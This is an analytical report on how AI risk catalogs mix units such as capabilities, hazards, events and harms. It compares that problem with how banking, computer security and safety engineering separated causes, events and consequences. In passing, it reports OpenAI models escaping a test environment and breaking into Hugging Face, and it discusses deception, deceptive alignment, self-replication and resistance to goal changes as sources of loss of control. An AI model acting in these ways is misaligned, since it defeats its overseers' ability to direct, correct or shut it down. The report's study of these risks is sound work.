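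A missing label is even weaker evidence, since it means only that the company did not use that heading in that document. Before calling the omission a gap, a reader has to check whether the document covers earlier or later steps of the pathway, as with OpenAI and misalignment, and whether the company covers the risk in other documents, as with Anthropic and cyberattacks.

Shared names for levels have the same limits. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It found that companies define thresholds differently for the same risks, and that it is unclear whether levels are comparable even within one framework. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy had a CBRN-4 and an AI R&D-4, but the shared "4" does not show that the two were equally dangerous.

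Ziosi and colleagues trace this to a difference in units. The standards define risk criteria by consequences and likelihood, which apply to any danger. The frameworks mostly define them by capabilities specific to each danger, though Meta's outcomes are an occasional exception, and they seldom explain how a capability level corresponds to a likelihood or a severity. Levels of skill in biology and in AI research can't be compared until someone defines a common scale.

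The 2025 comparison also found that the standards give organizations a procedure for finding sources of risk, events, outcomes and impacts, while most of the frameworks start from a fixed set of risks, such as CBRN and cyberoffense. Starting from a fixed set probably helps explain why the labels mix units. "CBRN" names dangerous materials, "cyberoffense" names an activity and "AI R&D" names a field of work. A developer that begins with these labels can start testing without asking what kind of thing each one names.

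### Why developers still use capabilities

Developers can test capabilities before release, but they lack the accident records to estimate risk reliably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* adds a third option, the *compute threshold*, which applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Computing power is simple to measure, but developers can now build dangerous models with less of it than experts once expected. The Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise because they are more closely tied to the danger than compute and easier to measure than risk.

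Timing strengthens the argument, because many harms emerge only after other companies have built the model into their products, as Ziosi and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A developer that waited to measure harm would discover its mistake only after the harm had occurred.

In the invented example, Developer A can run its replication test before release and repeat it on the next model. Developer B has to guess how many people will attempt the crime. If the true number is ten times B's guess, and the chance of an attempt rises in proportion, B's estimate is a tenth of what it should be. An outsider could check only A's threshold, although B's is about the right thing.

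Still, A's result depends on how A runs the test. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tests may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have, and that small changes in the instructions can alter the results. A model that copies itself in 40% of A's trials might do so far more often for a determined criminal with better software. Two companies could therefore adopt A's exact threshold and get different results for the same model.

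Their broader objection is that test results alone cannot express risk, and that developers have little guidance on how to combine them with other evidence. Capability tests also reveal little about some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, which depends on who uses the model and for which decisions.

Ziosi and colleagues complain that developers' frameworks pay less attention to affordances and deployment than to capabilities and propensities. The complaint is generally fair, but there are exceptions. Meta rates a model for a particular type of release, Google DeepMind tries to test models with the kinds of tools users are likely to add, and Anthropic's misalignment threshold now depends partly on what its AI systems can access.

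Neglecting deployment matters much more when an outsider uses a capability threshold to rank companies than when a developer uses it only to trigger closer study. A company considers the attackers, safeguards and victims in that closer study, which the ranking leaves out.

Outsiders can sometimes read that study. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August show a chapter on misalignment that describes specific pathways, then argues separately about the models' covert capabilities, their known and unknown misalignment, and the safeguards. It also assesses the risk of each pathway. If another developer published such a chapter, a reader could compare the two step by step. But in the 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely disclose the threat models behind their frameworks.

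## Can every entry be sorted, and does it need to be?

An analyst can usually tell whether an entry is a capability, hazard, harm or cause when it describes a particular system in a particular setting. But a catalog entry is often only a word or two, with no system attached. Its unit can then depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary and whose losses the analyst counts. Critics of mixed lists nevertheless assume that every entry has a unit and that a careful reader can find it.

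### Boundaries and losses

In the voice fraud, the phone line is an affordance if "the system" means the voice model, but speaking over the phone is a capability if "the system" means a complete commercial calling service. Both classifications are correct under their own definition of the system. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk management standards offer little guidance on drawing boundaries around products that combine parts from several suppliers, as many AI products do.

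How an entry is sorted depends just as much on whose losses count. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in US securities filings, where the test for disclosure is whether a reasonable investor would consider the risk important. In one incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The lost traffic is a harm to the outlets, but for an investor in Google's parent company it is at most an event that could lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

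Analysts also disagree about which kinds of loss count as harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police handcuffed the student, who was not injured. Jiao and colleagues recorded the student's loss of rights and freedoms as a harm. Guide 51 covers only harm to health, property and the environment, so under its definition the incident looks like a hazardous event that ended without harm, unless the fright counts as an injury to health.

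### Deception, misinformation and loss of privacy

Three common entries show how far better wording can help:

| Entry | Unit | Wording that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Capability | The model can convince a tester of something false when told to |
| Deception | Propensity | The model misleads users without being told to |
| Deception | Event | The model misleads a customer about a refund |
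| Misinformation | Hazard | A chatbot's answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine |
| Misinformation | Event | A patient believes the answer and takes that dose |
| Misinformation | Harm | The patient falls ill |
| Loss of privacy | Event | A stranger obtains a patient's medical record |
| Loss of privacy | Harm | The patient no longer controls who knows about the illness |

The wordings for deception require different evidence. A tester can measure the capability by instructing the model to mislead somebody. To measure the propensity, the tester has to give the model a reason to mislead and let it choose. A company that has run only the first test can't say how often its model deceives people in ordinary use.

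The system boundary matters here too, because deception requires somebody to believe a falsehood. If the system is the model alone, a test can show that it produces false statements, but not that it deceives anyone. To show deception, the analyst has to include a person, or a stand-in for one, in the system.

"Misinformation" can refer to a false statement, its spread or the resulting damage. The MIT taxonomy partly separates these, with one subdomain for false or misleading information and another for damage to the information ecosystem, the shared supply of news and facts. Allmendinger and colleagues kept the two apart when they matched incidents to filings. Otherwise, a company's warning that its chatbot may be inaccurate would count as disclosing a danger to public debate. They also tried matching by MIT's seven broad domains. The share of incidents whose type of risk the company never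 disclosed fell from 50% to 42%, so the broader categories made companies look more forthcoming. (That drop reflects all seven domains, not just misinformation.)

Damage to the information ecosystem is harder to reword than the patient's illness. It may come from many false stories, none of which does measurable damage alone. Someone who thinks a harm needs an identifiable victim could classify it as an event, because it is a change of circumstances, while someone who counts losses to institutions would call it a harm.

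Privacy is the hardest of the three. Pownall and Kanayama do not count a security breach as a harm in itself, while Abercrombie and colleagues count lost confidentiality as one. A case from Spain supports the second view. Students in Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates, which then circulated in group chats. Jiao and colleagues recorded a harm to the girls' dignity, reasoning that being shown to others in this way is itself the harm. By the same reasoning, a stranger who reads a patient's medical record has harmed the patient, even if the stranger does nothing with it.

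The disagreement is about what counts as harm, so rewording the entry cannot resolve it. The compiler has to choose a rule, such as "losing control of personal information is a harm even if nothing else follows", and apply it throughout the catalog.

### Disputes over "hazard"

An entry's wording can settle which unit it belongs to only if readers agree on what the units are called, and they do not agree on "hazard". Guide 51 uses the word for a source of potential harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that monitors AI incidents, uses it for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of AI speech generators, uses it for a source or a situation with potential for harm, which could cover both meanings.

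Suppose the clerk in the voice fraud gets suspicious and hangs up. For the OECD, the failed call is a hazard. Under Guide 51, the call is a hazardous event, and the hazard is the ability to imitate voices. Anyone who added up "hazards" from sources with different definitions would mix units without noticing.

Khlaaf insists on separating hazards, risks and threats, and warns that misused safety terms can give people a false sense of safety. Threats belong to security, where an undesirable event can compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. But Khlaaf also allows that a threat can count as a type of hazard, so the separation is incomplete. The hazard in Khlaaf's table, text with a harmful bias, also includes the harm in its description. A stricter version would mention only the biased text and leave the harm to the severity column.

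*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds the line between hazards and harms less simple than it looks. The paper is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It says that Guide 51's hazardous events "appear to be analogous" to what alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, call threat models. The comparison helps translate between the two fields, but it is loose because a hazardous event is a single occurrence, while a threat model covers a whole pathway.

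Feakins and colleagues' main example is goal misspecification, in which designers give a system a goal that differs from what they want. Safety engineers already recognize this as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides.

Guide 51 sets no minimum size for a hazardous event, so the amount of damage doesn't change an entry's unit. A misspecified goal is a hazard in both a warehouse robot and a superintelligence, and the system acting on that goal is an event in both. The amount of damage determines whether a safety case about catastrophes has to cover the event. It still matters who decides which harms a safety case must cover, but that is a question of scope rather than units.

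Feakins and colleagues also mix units. Their worked example has "CBRN capabilities" and "Deceptive Alignment" as its two "hazardous events". A capability is not an event, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, is closer to a propensity. This does little to weaken their argument, because the controls they set out for both entries during development, at deployment and afterwards would be just as useful under a more accurate heading.

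They and Khlaaf disagree less than they seem to. Khlaaf proposes specifying a system's operating conditions before looking for hazards, as engineers do for self-driving cars, and considers the risks of general-purpose models intractable without this step. Specifying those conditions also fixes the boundary, which makes strict sorting much easier. A catalog meant for every AI system cannot specify one set of operating conditions, so some of its entries will stay ambiguous however carefully the compiler defines the terms.

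### Do independent coders agree?

No published study appears to have asked independent coders to sort risk entries by unit. The closest evidence comes from studies where people or language models sorted incidents into other categories.

Jiao and colleagues had two people code 1,331 incidents involving children and checked their agreement on 150 of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.73 on the category of harm and 0.67 on the failure behind it. By the usual convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Agreement was lowest, at 0.58, on whether to flag a case as a plausible worst case, a flag used when reports could not confirm that the harm had fully materialized. This judgment is close to distinguishing an event from a harm. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by adopting a rule to assume the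 worst in unclear cases.

Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models as coders, with a human check on a sample. Agreement between the models was high on which of the 24 MIT subdomains an incident belonged to (0.88–0.90), and lower on whether the harm arose from the system's capabilities, its interaction with people or its effects on society (0.73–0.80). The second question is more like sorting by unit, so the lower score suggests that entries would be harder to sort by unit than by topic. Both models came from Anthropic and may make similar errors, which could make both scores too high.

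Expertise may also matter. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders labeled five AI security incidents, and their labels overlapped by 71% on average. They disagreed most about harm, and two of them had much less background in that subject than the third.

Some of this disagreement is fixable. Abercrombie and colleagues collected more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and used the disagreements to find and rewrite contentious definitions. They expect agreement to improve but probably never be perfect.

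All these coders had descriptions of actual incidents. Someone sorting a bare label such as "privacy" would have less information, so agreement might well be lower. A small test, in which a dozen coders sort the 24 MIT subdomains using a page of definitions, would be enough for a first estimate.

Even perfect agreement on units would not make rankings reliable. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged the likelihood and severity of 895 harms, with three raters per harm. Although every entry was supposed to be a harm, average agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance.

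### The case for mixed lists

The best argument for a mixed list is that it helps people think of dangers they would otherwise miss. An engineer may start from what a model can do, a security team from an attacker, and a lawyer from an injured customer. A list with all three kinds of entry gives each of them a place to start.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend taxonomies to companies that aim to build AI with human-level abilities. They say taxonomies reduce blind spots, give managers and researchers a common understanding of the risks, and supply material for checklists and scenarios. They also deliberately use "risks" for both final outcomes and risk sources, because a risk source has sources of its own and often deserves its own assessment.

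One of the techniques they review, the fishbone diagram, shows why this is reasonable. Analysts put an undesired outcome at the head of a fish and draw its causes as bones. The head could be a takeover by a misaligned AI system, with situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) among the bones. But Koessler and Schuett suggest that situational awareness could also be the head of another diagram, as the outcome to explain, for a team that wants to know how a model might acquire it.

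But they do not defend mixed lists as such, and their best examples of finding gaps come from schemes that separate different questions. One such scheme, by researchers at Google DeepMind, combines three technical sources of misalignment with two paths to catastrophe. Two of the six combinations contain only question marks, which shows researchers where to look. A mixed list has no empty cells, so it can't reveal a gap in this way. Neither argument is based on an experiment comparing people who used a mixed list with people who used a sorted one.

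Koessler and Schuett also warn that taxonomies are rarely comprehensive, and advise companies to keep at least two complementary ones for catastrophic risks. Sorted lists can also create the false sense of completeness that Ziosi and colleagues mention, perhaps more strongly than miscellaneous ones, because a neat grid looks finished even if its designer left out an important question.

A second argument, with weaker evidence, is that mixed lists can serve many audiences at once. Abercrombie and colleagues chose to list only harms, partly because they wanted a taxonomy that the general public could understand. A parent or a journalist may find "financial loss" easier to understand than "prompt injection".

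The danger of sorting too early is better documented. The AI Incident Database originally accepted only harms and near-harms. According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), within two years of its launch it had built up a backlog of reports that didn't qualify but showed where AI might cause harm. To keep these reports without counting them as incidents, the database's editors proposed a second category, "issues", for risks of harm that had not yet led to an event. This supports keeping entries that are hard to sort, but also labeling them.

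A label may also need to change later. A database leak, for example, may look like a near miss until it emerges months later that a blackmailer used the data. *Not My Voice!* notes that CSET's scheme for coding incidents allows harm designations to change over time.

### Whose harms get a name

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that no taxonomy can be neutral. They say that naming a risk is a human choice about what to measure and address, which affects whose harms get priority and who has to deal with them. If people describe risk as something inside a model, they will look to the AI company's engineers for a solution and pay less attention to rights, accountability and remedies for those affected.

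One example is the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. News coverage focused on a "rogue" agent, although an independent investigation also described human decisions about the test's design that contributed to the break-in. "Rogue" describes a propensity of the model, while the design decisions are a cause. Both descriptions can be true, but a list that includes only propensities would leave out the design decisions.

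The securities filings show how much one perspective can leave out. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies apply a fairly consistent rule about whose losses to include in the filings, but this omits most losses to everyone else.

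Kennedy and Vargas Campos argue in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* that a general taxonomy can also conflict with the norms and values of the sector that has to use it. For example, a hospital and a newspaper may reasonably disagree about when it is harmful to publish that a person is ill.

These objections are good reasons to include several perspectives and to let affected people help choose the entries, but they don't justify leaving the units unmarked. If "privacy" could mean either a leak or a patient's loss, a company can claim to cover it by securing a server without ever considering the patient. Marking the unit makes the choice that Domino and Weedon describe easier to see and dispute.

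### Which uses the defense covers

The arguments for mixed lists are strongest at the start of an inquiry. If "voice imitation" and "fraud" overlap in a brainstorm, a team may think of the same crime twice, but that wastes only a few minutes. In a search index, overlap can even help, since readers search with different words. The MIT team's defense of its repository as a general foundation is also most convincing for these early uses.

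A list's breadth does not justify adding up or ranking entries that overlap. A broad list probably helped the experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* consider competition between developers, but that entry still overlapped with dangerous capabilities. Breadth does not make comparisons between companies reliable either, because a tick next to "deception" could mean that a company tested what a model can do or what it tends to do.

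A checklist can both prompt discussion and serve as evidence. In a design meeting, the word "deception" may be enough to start a useful discussion. If the company later shows the completed checklist to an auditor, the entry has to specify what the team tested.

An analyst can still sort a list that has borderline entries. If it is unclear whether a leaked medical record is an event or a harm, the analyst can count it each way and report both results. If the ranking stays the same, the analyst does not need to settle the question to use the ranking.

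## How did banking, computer security and safety engineering handle the same confusion?

Three fields had mixed lists before anyone cataloged AI risks. Bank supervisors wanted to add up losses from many banks, computer security teams wanted to compare break-ins, and safety engineers wanted to foresee accidents. Each field ended up listing events, causes and consequences separately.

### Banking: one loss, filed once

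Operational risk is a bank's risk of losing money through failed processes, people or systems, or through outside events, rather than through bad loans or falling markets. It covers rogue traders, floods and typing errors. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, needed data to work out how much capital banks should hold against such losses.

People, processes, systems and outside events are causes, and losses are hard to sort by cause. If a trader hides a loss because the software allows it and nobody checks, all three internal causes apply. Moosa (2007), in *The Taxonomy of Operational Risk*, cites a complaint by Peccia that people in the field still confused causes with effects, and that the usual lists of causes made double counting likely. Moosa's own table of operational risk "by cause" supports the complaint because it includes hacking,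 which is an act, and employee injury, which is a harm.

*QIS 2* (2001), the Basel Committee's request for three years of loss data, instead sorted each loss into one of seven event types, such as external fraud or damage to physical assets, and one of eight lines of business. A separate worksheet divided the losses among six effects, including write-downs, legal costs, fines and repayments to third parties. If an employee's fraud led to a $3 million write-down and a $1 million fine, the bank would record one event with a $4 million loss. The voice fraud would appear once, as external fraud, rather than four times, as in the invented risk register.

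The committee also had to define what counts as one event. Repeated frauds by the same employee in the same subcategory counted as one event, as did two storms within 72 hours if they hit exactly the same area. A loss that affected two lines of business kept the same reference number in both.

This repair was incomplete. The request had no column for causes, and the event types still included some, since internal and external fraud differ by who commits them. The event type "Damage to physical assets" is nearly the same as one of the six effects. In the Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003), which reproduces the committee's later table, the definition of internal fraud begins with "Losses due to acts", which combines an effect (losses) with an event (acts).

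Even so, the scheme was good enough for pooling loss data from different banks. Moosa reports that 89 banks submitted 47,269 losses for 2001, totalling €7.8 billion. External fraud made up 43% of the events, while errors in executing and processing transactions accounted for 29% of the amount lost. Some losses remained unclassified.

### Adding causes and impacts

ORX, an association of financial firms that pools data on operational losses, surveyed 44 large firms in 2018. According to ORX's *Developing an industry risk taxonomy*, 90% of them already used more than the Basel event types. The firms disagreed about whether some themes were risks, causes or impacts. Some avoided the question by adding "flags", which mark a theme on an entry without changing the entry's category.

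ORX drew up a reference taxonomy with three columns:

| Column | Categories |
|---|---|
| Causes | People, process, technology, external events |
| Events | 15 categories, including fraud, transaction processing, third party, people and technology |
| Impacts | Financial, regulatory, client and customer, reputational, internal operational and employee |

"People" and "technology" each appear here as both a cause and an event, so the columns separate causes from events better than the labels do. A reader who finds "technology" in a bank's report still has to check which column it came from.

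ORX's *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020) filled in the cause and impact columns with categories from 50 firms, though ORX says it did not intend firms to adopt the taxonomy wholesale. Besides financial impacts, most of the firms recorded how an event hurt the firm, such as through its reputation, or whom it hurt, such as customers. ORX later added guidance on mis-selling, malice and third-party failure. Malice is a cause and mis-selling is an event, while a supplier's failure could be either, depending on whether the bank or the supplier is the system under study.

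ORX (2023) reports that over 60 members took part in a survey on the taxonomy, and that members said it saved them time and money. This evidence comes from the taxonomy's own publisher and concerns convenience rather than accuracy. *Tall order*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, says banks still vary in how they classify losses. One reason, according to ORX, is that firms build their taxonomies into reports, tools and committee structures, which makes the taxonomies expensive to change.

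European regulators have since added flags to their event taxonomy. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* describes a list of "attributes" that mark a characteristic or cause shared by events, whatever their type. A bank can therefore record a hacked payment as external fraud and flag it as cyber, without deciding whether "cyber" is a kind of event.

The original purpose of classifying the losses was to provide a basis for setting capital, but better classification did not achieve this. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing the CRR* (2026) explains that the EU's revised framework replaces all earlier ways of calculating this capital with a measure based on a bank's volume of business.

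### Computer security: seven steps in place of a list

In the 1990s, organizations that collected reports of computer break-ins could not combine their reports because each used its own terms. Howard and Longstaff tried to fix this in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998). Howard worked at Sandia National Laboratories, and Longstaff worked with the CERT Coordination Center, the response team that the US government set up after a worm spread across the internet in 1988.

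Howard and Longstaff reviewed earlier schemes, starting with plain lists of terms. One list of 24 included Trojan horses, password sniffing, excess privileges, denial of service and harassment. This list mixes different kinds of things. A Trojan horse is a tool, excess privileges are a weakness in the system, and denial of service is a result. Howard and Longstaff objected that the terms overlap, since a virus may contain a logic bomb, and that attackers use several methods at once. A complete list would also be too long to use and still wouldn't show how its entries were related.

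Grouping attacks by result alone, as corruption, leakage or denial, solved most of the overlap but revealed little about each attack. Howard and Longstaff instead broke an incident into seven steps, with a short menu for each. One of their examples is an intruder who captures passwords as they cross a network and then logs in with them. Suppose that the intruder is a criminal who wants money:

| Step | Capturing the password | Using the password |
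|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Professional criminal | Professional criminal |
| Tool | Script or program | User command |
| Vulnerability | Design (the network sends passwords unencrypted) | Design (a password is the only proof of identity) |
| Action | Read | Authenticate |
| Target | Data | Account |
| Unauthorized result | Disclosure of information | Increased access |
| Objective | Financial gain | Financial gain |

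The same incident could go under "password sniffing" or "masquerading" on the list of 24 terms, but this scheme has a place for both. The steps also nest, which helps with counting. An action and a target make an *event*, the five middle steps make an *attack*, and one or more attacks by related attackers make an *incident*, so this criminal's two attacks count as one incident.

The menus have only 45 terms between them, yet they allow a great many descriptions of a single attack:

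$$7 \times 8 \times 3 \times 11 \times 7 \times 5 \times 4 = 258{,}720$$

Many of these combinations are impossible, as Howard and Longstaff say of some pairs of action and target. But a list would need a new entry for each combination that occurred. A defender can also use the steps to see where to intervene, because breaking any one of them stops the attack, as encrypting the passwords would in this case.

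The scheme still depends on judgment. The tool categories overlap because a toolkit contains scripts, so Howard and Longstaff tell the classifier to pick the most sophisticated tool used. Someone else might call the second vulnerability in the table a configuration error. Howard and Longstaff list repeatability among their six tests of a good taxonomy, but they report no trial in which different people classified the same incidents. Their work had some influence. O'Reilly's *An Incident Taxonomy* says that an expanded version appeared in the *Computer Security Handbook* in 2002.

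A larger limitation is that the voice fraud has no matching target. The tools include talking people into giving up information, but all seven targets are computers, networks or their contents, so the clerk fits none of them. There is also no step for harm. "Corruption of information" could mean a defaced hobby page or an altered medical record, and the objective describes what the attacker wanted rather than what the victim lost.

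### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers often draw the same separation as a bow tie. The knot in the middle is one unwanted event, with lines connecting it to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers drawn across the lines on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right are meant to limit the damage once it has happened.

For the voice fraud, the event could be "the clerk sends the money". The criminal's intent and the cloned voice are on the left, with the filter and the callback rule as barriers. The company's loss is on the right, perhaps with damage to the finance director's reputation. The barrier on that side is the bank's attempt to recover the payment. Opacity fits better here than in most lists, because an engineer can attach it to the filter, which is the barrier it weakens.

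The analyst has to choose the knot, the event in the middle of the diagram. If it is "the criminal gets a cloned voice", the payment moves to the right and becomes a consequence. Two companies could therefore draw correct diagrams of the same fraud and disagree about which entries are causes. The diagrams can be compared only if they have the same event in the middle.

### STPA: start from the losses

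A bow tie represents an accident as the result of a chain of events. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this misses many accidents in systems that run on software. On car ferries in Washington state, anti-theft devices once disabled rental cars in transit because they detected movement with the engine off. The devices and the ferries all worked as designed, so there was no failure to put at the start of a chain.

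Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), fixes the order in which analysts name things:

1. The people with a stake in the system list the losses they cannot accept, such as injury, pollution or a failed mission.
2. Analysts identify the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings.
3. They turn each hazard around to get a constraint. "Aircraft come too close together in flight" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".
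4. They map who or what controls the system, and look for control actions that could break a constraint.
5. Only then do they work out the causes, such as a faulty sensor, a confused pilot or a bad requirement.

Every hazard is labelled with the numbers of the losses it can lead to, so the two lists stay separate but linked. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing hazards with their causes, and would remove common entries such as "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" from a list of hazards. They also suggest starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards, because it is harder to notice what is missing from a longer list.

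STPA uses "hazard" differently from ISO, which defines it as a source of potential harm. Under the ISO definition, the radioactive fuel in a nuclear plant is a hazard even when it is safely inside the reactor. In STPA, a hazard is a state that the system should never be in. The plant needs fuel to operate, so the hazard is the release of dangerous material, not the fuel itself. Similarly, voice cloning could be a hazard under the ISO definition, but a company that sells narrated audiobooks may need it to make its product. The STPA hazard would be something like "the service imitates a real person without that person's consent".

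Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because Leveson developed the method and the handbook cites workshop presentations as its evidence. The rule about naming losses first doesn't depend on STPA outperforming older methods.

### What carries over to AI

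Of the three fields' methods, the banks' bookkeeping is the easiest to apply to AI. An AI incident database can give each event one reference number, record causes and harms in separate columns, and set a rule for what counts as one event. If a criminal clones the voices of ten finance directors, that is one external fraud under the Basel Committee's 2001 rule, but ten entries in a database that counts victims. Either rule works, but counts from databases with different rules can't be compared.

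The banks' statistics transfer much less well, because catastrophic AI harms have little record. If 89 similar and independent banks all get through a year without a ruinous fraud, the yearly chance for each is probably below about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A global catastrophe has only one world to happen in, so there is nothing to pool. Five years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above 45%:

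$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

Even that assumes a constant risk, which is implausible while AI systems keep improving. Separate columns would make the few existing records easier to read but wouldn't supply the missing ones, so analysts have to estimate such risks some other way, for example by adapting the probabilistic risk assessment used for nuclear plants.

Howard and Longstaff's steps suit criminals who use AI, provided the scheme adds people to its targets and a column for harm. They are less suited to AI systems that act by themselves, because the 1998 scheme defines an attacker as an individual with an objective and classes an "autonomous agent", meaning a virus or worm, as a tool. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test without being told to, so an analyst would have to leave the attacker blank or classify the models as attackers. The scheme also excludes accidents,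 because an attack has to be intentional.

STPA is hard to apply to general-purpose models because they have no single intended use. An aircraft should never come too close to another aircraft, whoever is flying it. But a model that writes code to break into a network may be helping a security firm test a client's defenses, or helping a thief. The analyst can write a hazard for the security firm's product, such as "the system attacks a network whose owner has not agreed to the test", but not for the model by itself. A few states are unacceptable in almost any use, such as a model copying itself to other computers without its operator's permission, so a developer could start an STPA list before it knows its customers. But it could not add most forms of misuse until somebody decided what the product was for.

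## Which designs keep the units apart, and what do they cost?

A compiler of AI risks can keep the units apart by putting them in separate lists, by giving every entry the same labeled fields, or by tracing the steps from a source to a harm. Separate lists take the least work. Tracing the steps takes the most, but it lets readers work out things they can't learn from lists, such as which safeguard would prevent the most harm.

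### Separate lists

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 academic documents on AI risks large enough to affect whole societies or economies. One table lists 13 types of risk, such as discrimination and damage to the environment. Another lists 50 sources of risk, such as opaque AI networks and terrorists' access to AI. A count of the types of risk therefore doesn't include opacity.

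Each table still mixes units. Uuk and colleagues say their sources are "of many different kinds". "Ability to persuade" is a capability, while "widespread use of persuasion tools" is what people do with it. Among the types of risk, "environment" is a harm, but "governance" covers failures of regulation and oversight, which are missing barriers. Governance also appears among the sources, as "rapid development outpacing regulation". Uuk and colleagues call this a first version, based on a rapid review, and plan to refine it.

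Gipiškis and colleagues label every item in their catalog as either a risk source or a risk management measure, so the mixed headings matter less than they seem to. This would help anyone who compares laws with risks, since laws mostly describe management measures. But a capability, a property and a person's failure to act are all labeled risk sources, so the labels don't distinguish one kind of source from another.

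In an appendix, Gipiškis and colleagues object that the MIT repository's two taxonomies do not cleanly separate cause from effect, because a domain such as AI system failures can also be a cause. They sketch an alternative with one taxonomy for harms and another for the dimensions of risk sources. Their taxonomy of harms has subheadings such as "criminal activities" and "political usage", which are things people do. Most of the subheadings match categories in AIR 2024, which drew its categories largely from policies on how customers may use AI. Their definition of harm includes negative events, so a cyberattack fits it, but under a narrower definition their list of harms also mixes units.

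The most detailed separation is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow it to comply with the EU AI Act. Its first appendix has separate lists for different questions:

- What is at stake? There are five broad types of risk, including risks to public health and to fundamental rights.
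- What could give rise to the risk? The appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources.
- Which risks must every signatory assess? There are four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offense, and harmful manipulation.

In this design, autonomous replication is a capability, and loss of control is a risk it might lead to. Other sources of risk include opacity and the number and motives of people who might misuse the model.

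A few entries are oddly placed. "Lack of performance reliability" is under propensities, although it is closer to a property. One entry under capabilities covers any capability that could cause serious and persistent infringement of fundamental rights. This defines a capability by the harm it could cause, so a developer can't test for it without first working out which capabilities could cause that harm.

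### The Code's four specified risks

The four risks that every signatory must assess are not all of one kind:

| Specified risk | What the definition describes | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents | Capability |
| Cyber offense | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Capability |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior | Capability |
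| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Event |

Three of the definitions describe what a model enables people to do, for example by lowering the barriers for an attacker, which makes these risks hard to tell from their sources. "Offensive cyber capabilities" is a source, and the matching risk is that a model enables cyberattacks. Loss of control is easier to separate from its sources because it describes something that happens in the world. The Code says it may emerge from self-replication, deception or resistance to changes in a model's goals, among other things.

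This mixture causes fewer problems than it would in a bare checklist, because signatories also have to write scenarios, model the pathways and estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk. These steps supply the units missing from the risk's name.

The mixture matters more when signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code requires them to define tiers for each of the four specified risks by what a model can do, and lets them add propensities or risk estimates. For loss of control, one developer could define its tiers only by the ability to self-replicate, and another could add an estimate of how often people would lose control. Both would comply, but an outsider couldn't tell whose tiers were stricter.

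### Typed records

Unlike separate lists, a *typed record* shows which source leads to which harm, because each entry has a field for each unit. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* presents one such format, the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which computers can search. It has fields for risk sources, risks, consequences, impacts and the controls that address them. A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk, and an impact is what that outcome does to people, society or the environment.

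One of AIRO's three test cases is Uber's system for checking drivers' identities by face recognition. If the system failed to recognize a driver twice in a row, the driver lost their contract. Drivers from ethnic minorities were among those affected. In a mixed list, this case might appear under "bias", "misidentification" or "job loss". With AIRO, the failed check and the lost livelihood can go in separate fields of one record.

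AIRO has no field for events. It adapts the ISO definition of a consequence as the outcome of an event, but replaces "event" with "risk". A companion vocabulary provides terms for the fields, with 44 risk sources but only four consequences and five impacts, so anyone who wants to describe harms in detail has to add their own terms. AIRO is also designed for AI systems with a particular use, not for general-purpose models.

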